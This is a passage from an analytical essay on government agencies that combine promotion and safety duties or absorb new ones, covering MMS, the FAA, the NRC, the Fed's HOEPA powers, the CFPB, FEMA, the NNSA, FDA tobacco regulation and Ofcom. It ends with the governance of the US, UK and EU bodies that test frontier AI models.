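Leasing is a harder case for Carrigan, because the leasing and safety staff worked side by side. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement allowed development to override safety, but attributes the choice between them to presidents, Congress and the public. Between 1996 and 2009, the budgets for leasing and for evaluating oil reserves grew by 3.7% a year, while the budget for regulation grew by 2.3%. Congressional committees discussed offshore regulation in 21 hearings during MMS's first 13 years and in only one during the next 15. In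 1991, Americans who put the environment before economic growth outnumbered those with the opposite view by almost four to one, but by early 2010 they were a minority. *Reform in Real Time*, a later essay by Carrigan, also links the break-up of MMS to public and political attitudes.

The argument about revenue is persuasive, but the one about leasing is less so, because political pressure and divided duties can both be causes. A president who wants more drilling will probably get it more easily from an agency that already sells leases than from one whose staff work only on safety. But Carrigan's evidence does show that a separate regulator would have faced the same president, budget committees and public, and might have yielded to them too.

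Carrigan also notes that the amount of oil companies spilled offshore fell from nearly 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 to about 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. MMS cited the industry's safety record to justify working closely with the large producers. The record was real but a poor guide to the risk of a very large and very rare blowout in deep water.

### The Federal Aviation Administration after 1996

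The FAA lost its duty to promote aviation long before the failure it is now best known for. The agency began work in 1958 with instructions both to promote civil aviation and to make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. Three months earlier, an FAA office had recommended that the agency consider re-examining the airline's fitness to fly, but the FAA let it keep flying.

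Later that year Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce and made safety the FAA's highest priority, but the change was smaller than it looked. Legislators wrote in their report on the bill that they meant only to address a public perception of conflict, not to alter the FAA's organisation or functions. The law still called on the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had long delegated certification work to outsiders, and for the MAX it relied heavily on Boeing's own employees. It at first delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment of the flight-control software that pushed the nose down in both accidents. Boeing had made that software more powerful during development, and important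 FAA officials did not know. In 2020 the House transportation committee described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

The FAA's duty to promote aviation does not easily explain this, because Congress had deleted most of that duty twenty years earlier, in 1996. The FAA had too few engineers to check everything itself, and Boeing was rushing to match a new Airbus. Congress had repeatedly pressed the agency to delegate more of its checking, most recently in a law that President Trump signed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash. An agency can therefore favour an industry's timetable without being told to promote the industry. A defender of separation could reply that the 1996 law was not a fair test, because it changed a few words and left the same people doing the same work.

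Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and the FAA took back from Boeing the power to certify each finished MAX as fit to fly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The head of the FAA told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing certify some finished aircraft again. These reforms all concerned who does the checking rather than promotion, and the checking seems closer to the cause.

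### A comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan also looked for a pattern across the federal government. From 2002 to 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office graded almost every federal programme. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and used the part of each grade that measured whether the programme had met its goals. Carrigan then averaged these scores for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

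| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulation with other work scored about 9 points lower than all the others together. If the groups did not differ, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and either its political leanings or its parent department. The Cato Institute's *Structured to Fail*, a review of the 2017 book, reports that the mixed agencies scored 32% below other regulators and 17% below non-regulators. The averages in the thesis give gaps of 24% and 15%. The review's figures fit the reverse comparison, in which the other regulators scored 32% higher than the mixed agencies.

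Mixed agencies do worse, as the conventional view holds, but the scores do not fit the usual explanation that they neglect regulation in favour of their other work. Their regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so both kinds of work suffered about equally. Agencies that combined other kinds of programme, such as research and grants, did not generally do worse. The only exception was direct services provided by federal employees.

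Confusion about goals explains part of the performance gap between mixed agencies and others. In a survey of federal employees, 29% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Carrigan still found a performance gap after allowing for this, and suspects that difficulty with coordination accounts for some of it. Officials can reduce a conflict by keeping two groups of staff apart, as MMS did with its revenue collectors, but the groups then find it harder to work together when they need to.

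The later article *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* comes closer to the conventional view. It finds that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies at the same time, as when an agency must both help a firm and inspect it.

These scores are limited evidence about safety. They measure whether a programme met its stated goals, so an agency with modest goals could score well until a disaster happened. The budget office was part of a Republican administration, and agencies with more conservative leanings scored higher, although Carrigan allowed for this in the main comparison. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The mixed category is also much wider than the cases above, because it includes regulators that give out research grants as well as those that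 promote the industry they police. The comparison is good evidence that agencies with mixed tasks generally perform worse, but it is little help in judging whether promotion in particular makes an industry more dangerous.

### The complaint against a regulator with one task

Critics of the NRC make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety stifled nuclear power. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, presents the break-up of the AEC as a turning point for the industry but offers no evidence. The critics' reasoning resembles the explanation for the FDA's caution over new drugs. The NRC takes the blame for a meltdown, but not for a reactor that no company built or for deaths from the smoke of the coal plant that ran instead. Under the AEC, someone in the agency at least had the job of pointing out the harm delay would do.

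Some evidence supports the complaint. After Three Mile Island, the NRC changed its requirements while many plants were half built, and their owners had to redo finished work. Applicants still pay heavily for reviews. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of labour to prepare one design for approval.

But the NRC cannot have started the decline in reactor orders, which began before the agency opened in 1975. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis. High interest rates then made slow, expensive projects much harder to finance. Regulation may also have contributed to the decline, since the AEC was already tightening its own rules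 in the early 1970s.

Nuclear construction costs rose for several reasons. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) examined American plants built over several decades and found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, made up more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some of the indirect expenses may also have come from NRC regulation, since changing rules create work for engineers and supervisors.

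The two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are a similar case. The NRC took about four years to license them and issued the licences in 2012. The owners then took more than eleven years to bring the first reactor into service and twelve to bring in the second. The main contractor went bankrupt during construction, and the total cost passed $30 billion. An NRC rule on aircraft impacts forced changes to the design, but poor planning and construction caused much more of the delay.

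Congress has since moved the NRC part of the way back towards promoting nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required it to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise its rules, decide on licence applications within fixed deadlines of no more than 18 months, and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. A duty not to obstruct an industry needlessly is weaker than a duty to promote it, and a sensible regulator should consider the harm that delay can do. But the AEC's regulators had described their aim in much the same way, as safety without excessive requirements. The problem then was that the officials who decided what was excessive belonged to an organisation that wanted more reactors. In June 2025 the president also dismissed one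 of the NRC's commissioners, so a single mandate had not protected the agency from pressure.

### Starting from disasters

People remember the AEC, MMS, the FAA and NISA because they failed, or because someone feared they would. Carrigan connects this to the availability heuristic, the tendency to think something is common because examples come easily to mind.

As an invented example, suppose a country has 100 agencies that both promote an industry and regulate its safety, and 100 that only regulate safety. Four in each group fail to prevent a disaster. Someone who studies only the eight disasters will find that four happened under agencies with a duty to promote. Investigators will find gifts, friendly emails and delayed rules in those agencies' files, and each story will be convincing. But the failure rate is 4% in both groups, which is visible only if the agencies that had no disaster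 are counted too. Investigators rarely read those agencies' files, which may contain just as much evidence of closeness to industry.

Some agencies have held both duties without obvious trouble. The US Agriculture Department promotes American meat and also inspects slaughterhouses. The FAA's office for commercial spaceflight has a legal duty to encourage the launches that it licenses. The rate of fatal accidents on American airlines fell substantially between 1958 and 1996, while the FAA had both duties. Better engines, radar and training explain much of that improvement, and a regulator responsible only for safety might have achieved more. Still, the FAA's record in those decades, taken alone, could be used to argue for combining the two duties.

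Counting every agency, as Carrigan did, avoids the bias towards failures, but it requires a measure that can't detect the rare disasters people most want to prevent. Case studies can at least show how a promotional duty affected a particular decision, such as the AEC's choice of which safety tests to fund.

Reforms are also hard to judge because disasters are rare. Governments usually divide an agency just after a disaster, and a quiet period will probably follow whatever they do. Forty-one years passed between the 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara and the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and much less time has passed since MMS was divided.

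## New duties that were neglected, absorbed or did well in an older agency

An agency can neglect a new duty even if it isn't responsible for promoting an industry. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, had legal power over abusive mortgages for fourteen years before it used that power broadly, although its mandate did not include helping mortgage lenders grow. Other agencies have done better with added duties. The Food and Drug Administration took on tobacco in 2009 and the British communications regulator Ofcom took on online safety in 2023, and both now have hundreds of people doing the work.

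### The Federal Reserve and abusive mortgages

Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) in 1994. Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024) describes the complaints behind it. Some came from elderly homeowners who borrowed to pay for something like a new roof and found they could not afford the payments.

HOEPA restricted a small class of very expensive loans, those with an interest rate more than 10 percentage points above comparable government debt or with very high fees. It also required the Fed, which already supervised many banks, to prohibit any other mortgage practice it found unfair or deceptive. This power mattered more than the loan restrictions because it covered all mortgages and every kind of lender.

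The Fed used its HOEPA authority sparingly. In December 2001 it lowered the interest threshold to 8 points and began to count the cost of a much-criticised type of credit insurance. Lenders largely stopped selling the insurance, which was a success, but the rest of the rule did little. Fed economists had data suggesting that HOEPA's coverage of subprime first mortgages, which went to borrowers with weak credit records, would rise from 9% to as much as 38%. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's draft staff report *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010) says it ended up covering about 1% of subprime loans. Lenders had probably changed their terms to stay under the threshold.

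By 2005 subprime loans made up about a fifth of new mortgages. The Fed issued its next HOEPA rule in July 2008, after much of the subprime market had disappeared. This one covered almost the whole market and required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

Fed officials waited partly because they worried that strict rules would cut off credit to people who had always found it hard to borrow. A loan with one large final payment, for instance, can suit a young borrower whose income is rising, even though it can ruin someone whose income is not. Officials also expected lenders to get around any list of banned practices, and preferred to act against individual offenders. Another reason was that many of the biggest subprime lenders were not banks, so no federal examiner visited them regularly and a new rule might have gone unenforced.

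The last reason is weaker than it looks, because some of these lenders were subsidiaries of companies that the Fed supervised. In January 1998 the Fed made it formal policy not to examine such subsidiaries routinely for breaches of consumer law, and not to investigate complaints about them. It did not reverse this policy until September 2009. A shortage of money can't explain the policy either, because the Fed covers its costs from its earnings, and its regional banks employed roughly 2,500 people in supervision in 2005.

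A better explanation is that the Fed turned consumer protection into the work it already did. In 2001, it and other regulators told banks with large subprime programmes to hold one and a half to three times as much capital against subprime loans as against ordinary ones. This protected the banks from defaults, but not the borrowers. The commission's staff thought that protecting banks and protecting borrowers were usually close aims. They are when a bank keeps the loans it makes, because it loses money if a borrower can't pay. But lenders were selling more and more of their mortgages to investors, so a loan that ruined the borrower could still be profitable for the company that made it.

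Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman until 2006, defended its record. His successor, Ben Bernanke, who had shared many of the doubts about new rules, later wrote that the story "isn't uplifting" and that HOEPA was probably the best tool available at the time.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In July 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and gave it the Fed's HOEPA powers, along with consumer powers from several other regulators. The bureau opened a year later. It could examine mortgage lenders that were not banks, which closed the gap Fed officials had complained about. By 2013 it had issued a new HOEPA rule and required mortgage lenders in general to check that borrowers could repay. At the start of 2025 it had about 1,700 staff and had obtained some $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers.

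The new agency clearly ended the neglect. It is harder to say whether it would have restrained the lending boom of the 2000s, because subprime lending had collapsed before the agency opened.

Congress tried to protect the independence of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in two ways. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not depend on annual votes in Congress, and the president could dismiss its director only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020 and upheld the funding arrangement in 2024. Neither protection was much use in February 2025, when Russell Vought, whom President Trump had made acting director, told the staff to stop work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. In April the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss almost nine-tenths of its employees. Congress then cut the most the bureau could draw in a year from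 about $823 million to about $446 million.

Lawsuits by the staff union and others kept the bureau open. In December 2025 the full federal appeals court in Washington agreed to rehear the case, which left an order against mass dismissals in force. The administration also argued that the Fed had no earnings to pay the bureau with because it had been making losses. A judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 Vought asked the Fed for $145 million. The bureau began 2026 with its legal powers intact, but it had dropped many of its lawsuits and much of its supervision.

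The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was easy to attack because it had a single, visible task. A consumer office that had stayed inside the Fed would have been harder to single out, but the Fed's record suggests it would also have done less to provoke opposition.

### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

President Carter formed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) from several disaster agencies in 1979, and it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security on 1 March 2003. FEMA had about 2,500 permanent posts, while the department had around 180,000 employees from 22 agencies and a mandate centred on terrorism. When President Bush proposed the department in 2002, The Nation's *Bush's New Dept* pointed out the risk of including FEMA, because the agency spent most of its resources on hurricanes, floods and similar disasters.

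FEMA's head had reported directly to the president, and from 1996 had sat in President Clinton's cabinet. After FEMA was merged into the Department of Homeland Security, its head reported through the department's secretary. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, also listed the extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping congressional oversight above FEMA as drawbacks of the merger.

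Michael Brown, who ran FEMA from 2003, complained that the Department of Homeland Security had taken tens of millions of dollars from FEMA's operating budget. A Senate inquiry later found that 15 to 20% of FEMA's posts had been vacant. The department moved grants for state and local preparedness to another office, and the Government Accountability Office found in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of funding for local emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. That month the department announced that it would take away the rest of FEMA's preparedness work.

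Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA was slow to deliver supplies and to find buses for people stranded in New Orleans. Congress approved about $62 billion for relief within two weeks, but once the storm had arrived, money could not replace the planning and staff that FEMA had lost to earlier cuts.

Congress kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but restored much of what the agency had lost. A reform law of October 2006 returned most preparedness work, including the grants, and barred the department from diverting FEMA's staff, assets or functions elsewhere for long-term use. It made FEMA's head the president's principal adviser on emergencies, who could make recommendations directly to Congress. The head also had to have emergency management experience and at least five years of senior leadership experience.

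*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) argues that the Department of Homeland Security was designed to put pressure on its agencies' older duties. President Bush resisted creating such a department for months after the attacks of September 2001, then proposed a very large one, full of agencies whose work had little to do with terrorism. The paper attributes this to the greater control that the merger gave the White House over those agencies. The plan gave them security duties without much new money, so their staff would have to take time from older work, some of which was regulation that the administration did not favour. The paper suggests that earlier presidents also used reorganisations to gain control of functions unrelated to the stated purpose.

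The Coast Guard fits this account well. In *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, Cuéllar describes how legislators from both parties tried to keep it out of the department because they expected its environmental and safety work to suffer. FEMA fits less well. Hurricane relief is popular with voters, so a president had little to gain by weakening it, and the demand for action after the attacks could alone explain why Bush changed his mind. FEMA's decline also falls between redirection and mission drift, because Congress and the president openly chose the new structure but nobody voted to prepare less for hurricanes.

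Poor leadership may explain the failure as much as the merger does, since FEMA has done both badly and well as an independent agency and inside the department. Brown had spent a decade as an official of a horse-breeding association before joining FEMA in 2001, two years before the merger. FEMA had also failed badly when it was independent, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager from Arkansas, took over in 1993 and turned it into a respected agency while it was still independent. Craig Fugate, who had managed emergencies in Florida, ran it inside the department from 2009 and won praise for the response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

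These examples show that the merger did not make failure certain, but they don't clear the department of blame. Fugate had the protections of the 2006 law, which Brown did not, and an agency with a competent head can still lose money and staff to its parent department. Congress evidently thought that both FEMA's position and its leader's qualifications mattered, since the law addressed both. The qualifications requirement was easy to get around. In May 2025 the administration put David Richardson, who had no background in managing disasters, in charge of FEMA without the formal title of administrator.

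### The National Nuclear Security Administration

After a security scandal at the Los Alamos laboratory, Congress passed a compromise law in 1999 that put nuclear weapons work under a semi-autonomous body inside the Department of Energy, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA, which opened in March 2000, has its own administrator and its own lines in the federal budget. Under the law, only the secretary and deputy secretary of energy may give its staff orders. The department resisted from the start. President Clinton told the energy secretary to let departmental officials hold NNSA posts at the same time, and Congress later banned the practice.

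In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stored its weapons-grade uranium. Congress then set up a panel on how the government managed its nuclear weapons work. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces. In their 2014 *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, they told Congress that the deterrent still worked. But their final report that November called the arrangements for governing it "inefficient and ineffective", a phrase the National Academies later quoted.

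The panel blamed much of this on the way officials had carried out the 1999 law. The department and the NNSA had overlapping headquarters staff for matters such as safety, security and purchasing. Departmental staff could not formally give orders to the NNSA, but they wrote rules for it and checked whether it followed them. A laboratory could therefore have to wait for approval from several offices, none of which was responsible for the final result. The NNSA also added to the problem through excessive control and avoidance of risk, which the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2015) listed among the panel's concerns.

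The NNSA's budget was about $11 billion in fiscal year 2014, so lack of money was not its main trouble. Most of the budget went to the contractors that run its laboratories and factories, and Congress limited the agency's main federal workforce to 1,690 people from October 2015, a small number to oversee so much spending.

The panel considered full independence for the NNSA but instead recommended that Congress put the work back under the energy secretary, as ExchangeMonitor's *Augustine Confident in NNSA Governance Panel Recommendations* (2014) reported, with a clearer chain of command and a more senior director. It reasoned that nuclear weapons need a cabinet member who is plainly responsible for them. Congress left the NNSA semi-autonomous, and the National Academies recorded several management reforms in the following years.

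### Tobacco at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA's existing powers were not enough to regulate tobacco. The agency claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it any. The FDA's usual test for medicines, that they be safe and effective, would also have been a poor fit. No cigarette is safe, so applying the test honestly would have meant a ban.

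In the Tobacco Control Act of June 2009, Congress wrote new rules for tobacco instead of leaving the FDA to adapt its old ones. The act gave the FDA a different test, under which a new product must be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". This means weighing the smokers who might switch to the product against the non-smokers who might take it up. The act also required the FDA to set up a Center for Tobacco Products, funded entirely by fees from tobacco companies.

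The centre is now large. In fiscal year 2025 it had $698.8 million in fee income and 1,090 staff, according to the FDA's report to Congress, *Tobacco Regulation Activities*. The staff included 97 people on paid leave awaiting dismissal. That year the FDA inspected about 119,000 shops. It sent about 11,600 warning letters and sought about 3,400 fines over sales to young people. The FDA and the customs service also seized more than 6.5 million unauthorised e-cigarettes in two joint operations.

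E-cigarettes are also the centre's main failure. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA denied about 187,000 applications to sell them, approved five, and ended the year with about 146,000 undecided. Meanwhile, millions of unauthorised products went on sale. Health groups complain that the FDA has been too slow to remove them, and vaping companies that it denies smokers a less harmful alternative. An outside review in 2022 found that the centre mostly reacted to one crisis after another. The law that funds the centre makes its work harder. It collects fees from makers of six kinds of tobacco product but none for e-cigarettes, which take up a sizable part of the centre's work. It has also fixed the total at $712 million a year since 2019, with no adjustment for inflation.

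Outside pressure reduced some of the delay. When the FDA postponed its review of e-cigarettes already on sale, health organisations sued. In 2019 a federal judge ordered the companies to apply within ten months, a deadline later extended to September 2020. The organisations could sue because the law gave the FDA a duty that a court could enforce.

Reserved fees gave the centre only limited protection from its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services. The department could not spend the fees on anything else, but it could tell the centre to spend less. In 2025 the department sent dismissal notices to 229 of the centre's employees. According to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control* (2026), this saved taxpayers nothing. The centre's director, Brian King, also lost his job, and Venable's *FDA Announces New Leadership While Dr. Makary Addresses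 Staffing Cuts* reported that his replacement, Bret Koplow, came from the FDA commissioner's office. The centre carried $374 million into the next year, much more than usual.

Most of the staff returned. A court blocked the layoffs in July 2025, and by February 2026 the FDA had withdrawn all but eight of the notices, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Filing Shows FDA Rescinded 229 CTP RIF Notices* (2026). The same lawsuit covered the smoking office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which depended on annual appropriations, but that office was still closed in April 2026. The difference suggests that fees and a statutory mandate help a body survive, though one pair of offices is weak evidence and the department may have had other reasons to treat the two offices differently.

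### Ofcom and online safety

Ofcom already regulated broadcasting, telephones, post and the radio spectrum when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The act requires websites and apps to assess and reduce the risk that users will come across illegal material, or that children will come across harmful material. Ofcom judges television programmes after viewers complain, but online it has to judge a company's systems because nobody could review every post. It had some practice from a smaller set of rules for video-sharing sites, which it had enforced since 2020.

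The new duty grew quickly without shrinking the old ones. Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) gives these budgets:

| Budget, £ million | 2022/23 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety | 41.6 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Core duties | 139.1 | 140.0 | 140.5 | 143.8 |

Funding for online safety rose by about 75% over the three years, while funding for the core duties rose by about 3%, which was a cut after inflation. In *Internet*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) put the online safety staff at about 550, a third of Ofcom's workforce. The enforcement team had just 50 people, according to Hoddinott's *'It's harrowing'*, a report for the radio station LBC. The law covers more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026).

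In the year to March 2026 Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines. Large companies including X, Reddit and Discord brought in age checks. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £730,000, £30,000 of it for not answering a request for information, and the site began checking ages (Ofcom, 2026). On 6 October it began investigating Meta, a much larger company (*Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026). These figures measure enforcement activity and don't show whether children now see less harmful material, which is harder to establish.

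Some newspapers and members of the House of Lords have called Ofcom too cautious, according to *Lessons in online safety* by the law firm Slaughter and May, which argued that enforcement was now getting under way. Others, including two American websites that have sued Ofcom, think the law reaches too far. Ofcom has particular difficulty with foreign companies. Between April 2025 and June 2026 it fined nine companies that were based abroad or gave no location, for a total of £6.1 million. In its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), it refused to disclose how much they had paid. Its online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, told a House of Lords committee that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site merely because the site has not paid a fine, and asked for that power (*Online Safety Act*, 2026).

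A separate agency would face the same foreign companies and limits on blocking. It would also have to wait for ministers, as Ofcom does with its power to make companies use approved technology to find terrorist material and child sexual abuse. By February 2026 Ofcom had not used this power because the minister had not yet approved the necessary accuracy standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026).

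### Comparing the five

| | Fed and HOEPA, 1994–2008 | FEMA, 2003–2005 | NNSA, to 2014 | FDA tobacco centre | Ofcom online safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money | No | Disaster relief only | Yes | Yes, from fees | Separate budget, but no industry fees yet |
| Own head | No | Yes, with less access to the president | Yes | Yes | A director inside Ofcom |
| Own legal powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but blurred | Yes | Yes |
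| Likeness to the host's other work | Partial | Low | High | Partial | Partial |
| Outside support | Consumer groups, with little political backing | Weak until Katrina | Uneven | Strong | Strong |
| Result | Neglect | Absorption | Poor management | Partial success | Partial success, still early |

All five had legal powers, so those can't explain the difference. How the law words a power seems to matter more. HOEPA required the Fed to prohibit unfair practices but let it decide what was unfair and when to act. The Tobacco Control Act and the Online Safety Act gave their regulators specific duties, some with deadlines, so outsiders could see when an agency was late.

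These features do not guarantee that a new duty will do well. The NNSA had its own money, its own head and work that the department understood well, but overlapping staff could still slow its decisions. Ofcom has less financial protection. Radio licence fees still fund its online safety work, and ministers let it keep them only until the industry starts to pay. It has grown anyway because ministers wanted it to.

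Outside support is the only feature in the table that separates the two partial successes from the other three cases. It plausibly matters, because an agency's head gets more credit for a new task when campaigners, parents and legislators press for it. But support is also the feature most open to hindsight, since it is easy to call support weak once a task has failed. The CFPB's experience also shows that no statute can guarantee outside support.

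Five cases are very few for this kind of comparison. If a feature has no effect and is present or absent in each case with equal probability, the chance that it will match the results in all five is 1 in 32. With five such features, the chance that at least one will match is about 15%, and with twenty it is about 47%. The features in this table were picked after reading the histories, which in effect means they were chosen from a long list.

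The cases also differ in age. Ofcom has had its full powers for little more than a year, while the Fed's failure is judged on fourteen years and a financial crisis. An observer at the end of 2001, seven years after HOEPA, might well have counted the Fed among the successes, because it had just issued a rule that its own economists expected to reach a large part of the subprime market.

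## AI testing bodies inside the American, British and European governments

Between November 2023 and February 2024, three governments each created a body to test or supervise frontier models. The Biden administration put the US AI Safety Institute in NIST, the measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department, and British ministers put theirs in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, set up an AI Office within itself. (Singapore based its institute at a university.) The three bodies started at almost the same time with similar tasks, so they are easier to compare than the Federal Reserve and FEMA, though the three governments differ in much more than their choice of host.

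| | US: CAISSI | UK: AISI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and technology ministry | European Commission |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute | Commission decision, plus powers in the AI Act |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About £66 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Very few | More than 100 technical staff | About 125 in 2025 |
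| Hiring | Federal rules | Civil service rules, with extra pay for technical skills | EU staff rules, often fixed-term contracts |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Legal power, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Publication | Guidance and reports on Chinese models | Research and some test results | Guidelines and a code of practice |

### A testing centre in a measurement laboratory

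NIST looked like a good host for the institute. It develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate, and companies are used to working with it. It had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI that October gave it more testing work. The administration announced the institute two days after the order.

NIST had little money to share. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 while cutting NIST's total budget by about a tenth. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) also gives a figure of "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026. That wording limits what NIST may spend on the centre but doesn't guarantee any spending, whereas ring-fencing would reserve money for it.

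In early 2024, some NIST employees reportedly objected to the choice of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, to lead the institute's safety work. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement worried about AI risk, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. James Q. Wilson would have expected this resistance when a new task seems to threaten an agency's culture. Christiano got the job that April despite the objections.

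In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year it had tested a model from each company jointly with the British institute and published the results. This was a respectable start for a body about a year old with $10 million, and NIST's reputation with industry probably helped.

### From safety to standards and innovation

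President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

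The statement gave CAISI six tasks. CAISI would help write voluntary standards, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and coordinate its testing with other agencies. It would compare American systems with those of rivals and look for back doors in the rival systems. It would also represent the United States abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

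That last task is close to trade promotion. If CAISI published evidence of a serious danger in an American model, foreign regulators would have a reason to restrict it. The centre therefore acquired competing mandates of its own, in addition to those of its parent department.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the centre had the same core mission under a new name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming more than cosmetic. Both are partly right, because the tests for weapons and hacking risks survived while the purpose of the work moved towards helping American companies compete. This was a redirection, which a cabinet secretary with authority over the centre announced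 and explained in public.

### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns became CAISI's next director in April 2026 and lasted only days. The White House removed Burns after realising that the new director had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts that the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose".

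Governments have good reason to worry about a tester who has worked for a company being tested. Conflict-of-interest rules usually deal with this by keeping officials out of decisions about their former employers. A ban on one company's former staff is much cruder, and it makes recruiting harder for a government because few people understand frontier models and many of them learned their work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

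Chris Fall took over a week later. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reported that Fall had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government. Fall resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason but promised a new director within weeks. An official told ExecutiveGov that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. If so, the resignation is less alarming than it appeared in the headlines, but this doesn't explain why the department had no permanent candidate ready.

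Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only in June, took charge of the centre as well. ABC News found in November that he was still the centre's acting director. NIST has thousands of staff working on subjects from atomic clocks to building fires, so its director can give a small AI centre only part of a working week. Someone who runs both is also badly placed to argue with NIST about the centre's money or staff.

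### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, a White House official, among those who gave the instruction.

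The report appeared a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA its role in testing. A national security memorandum followed four days after the order. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) read the two directives as a turn towards caution by an administration that had placed fairly few restrictions on AI companies. So the government began to take the dangers of frontier models more seriously in the same month that it told its civilian testers to publish less. The two changes are consistent if officials had come to see a model's hacking ability as a military secret.

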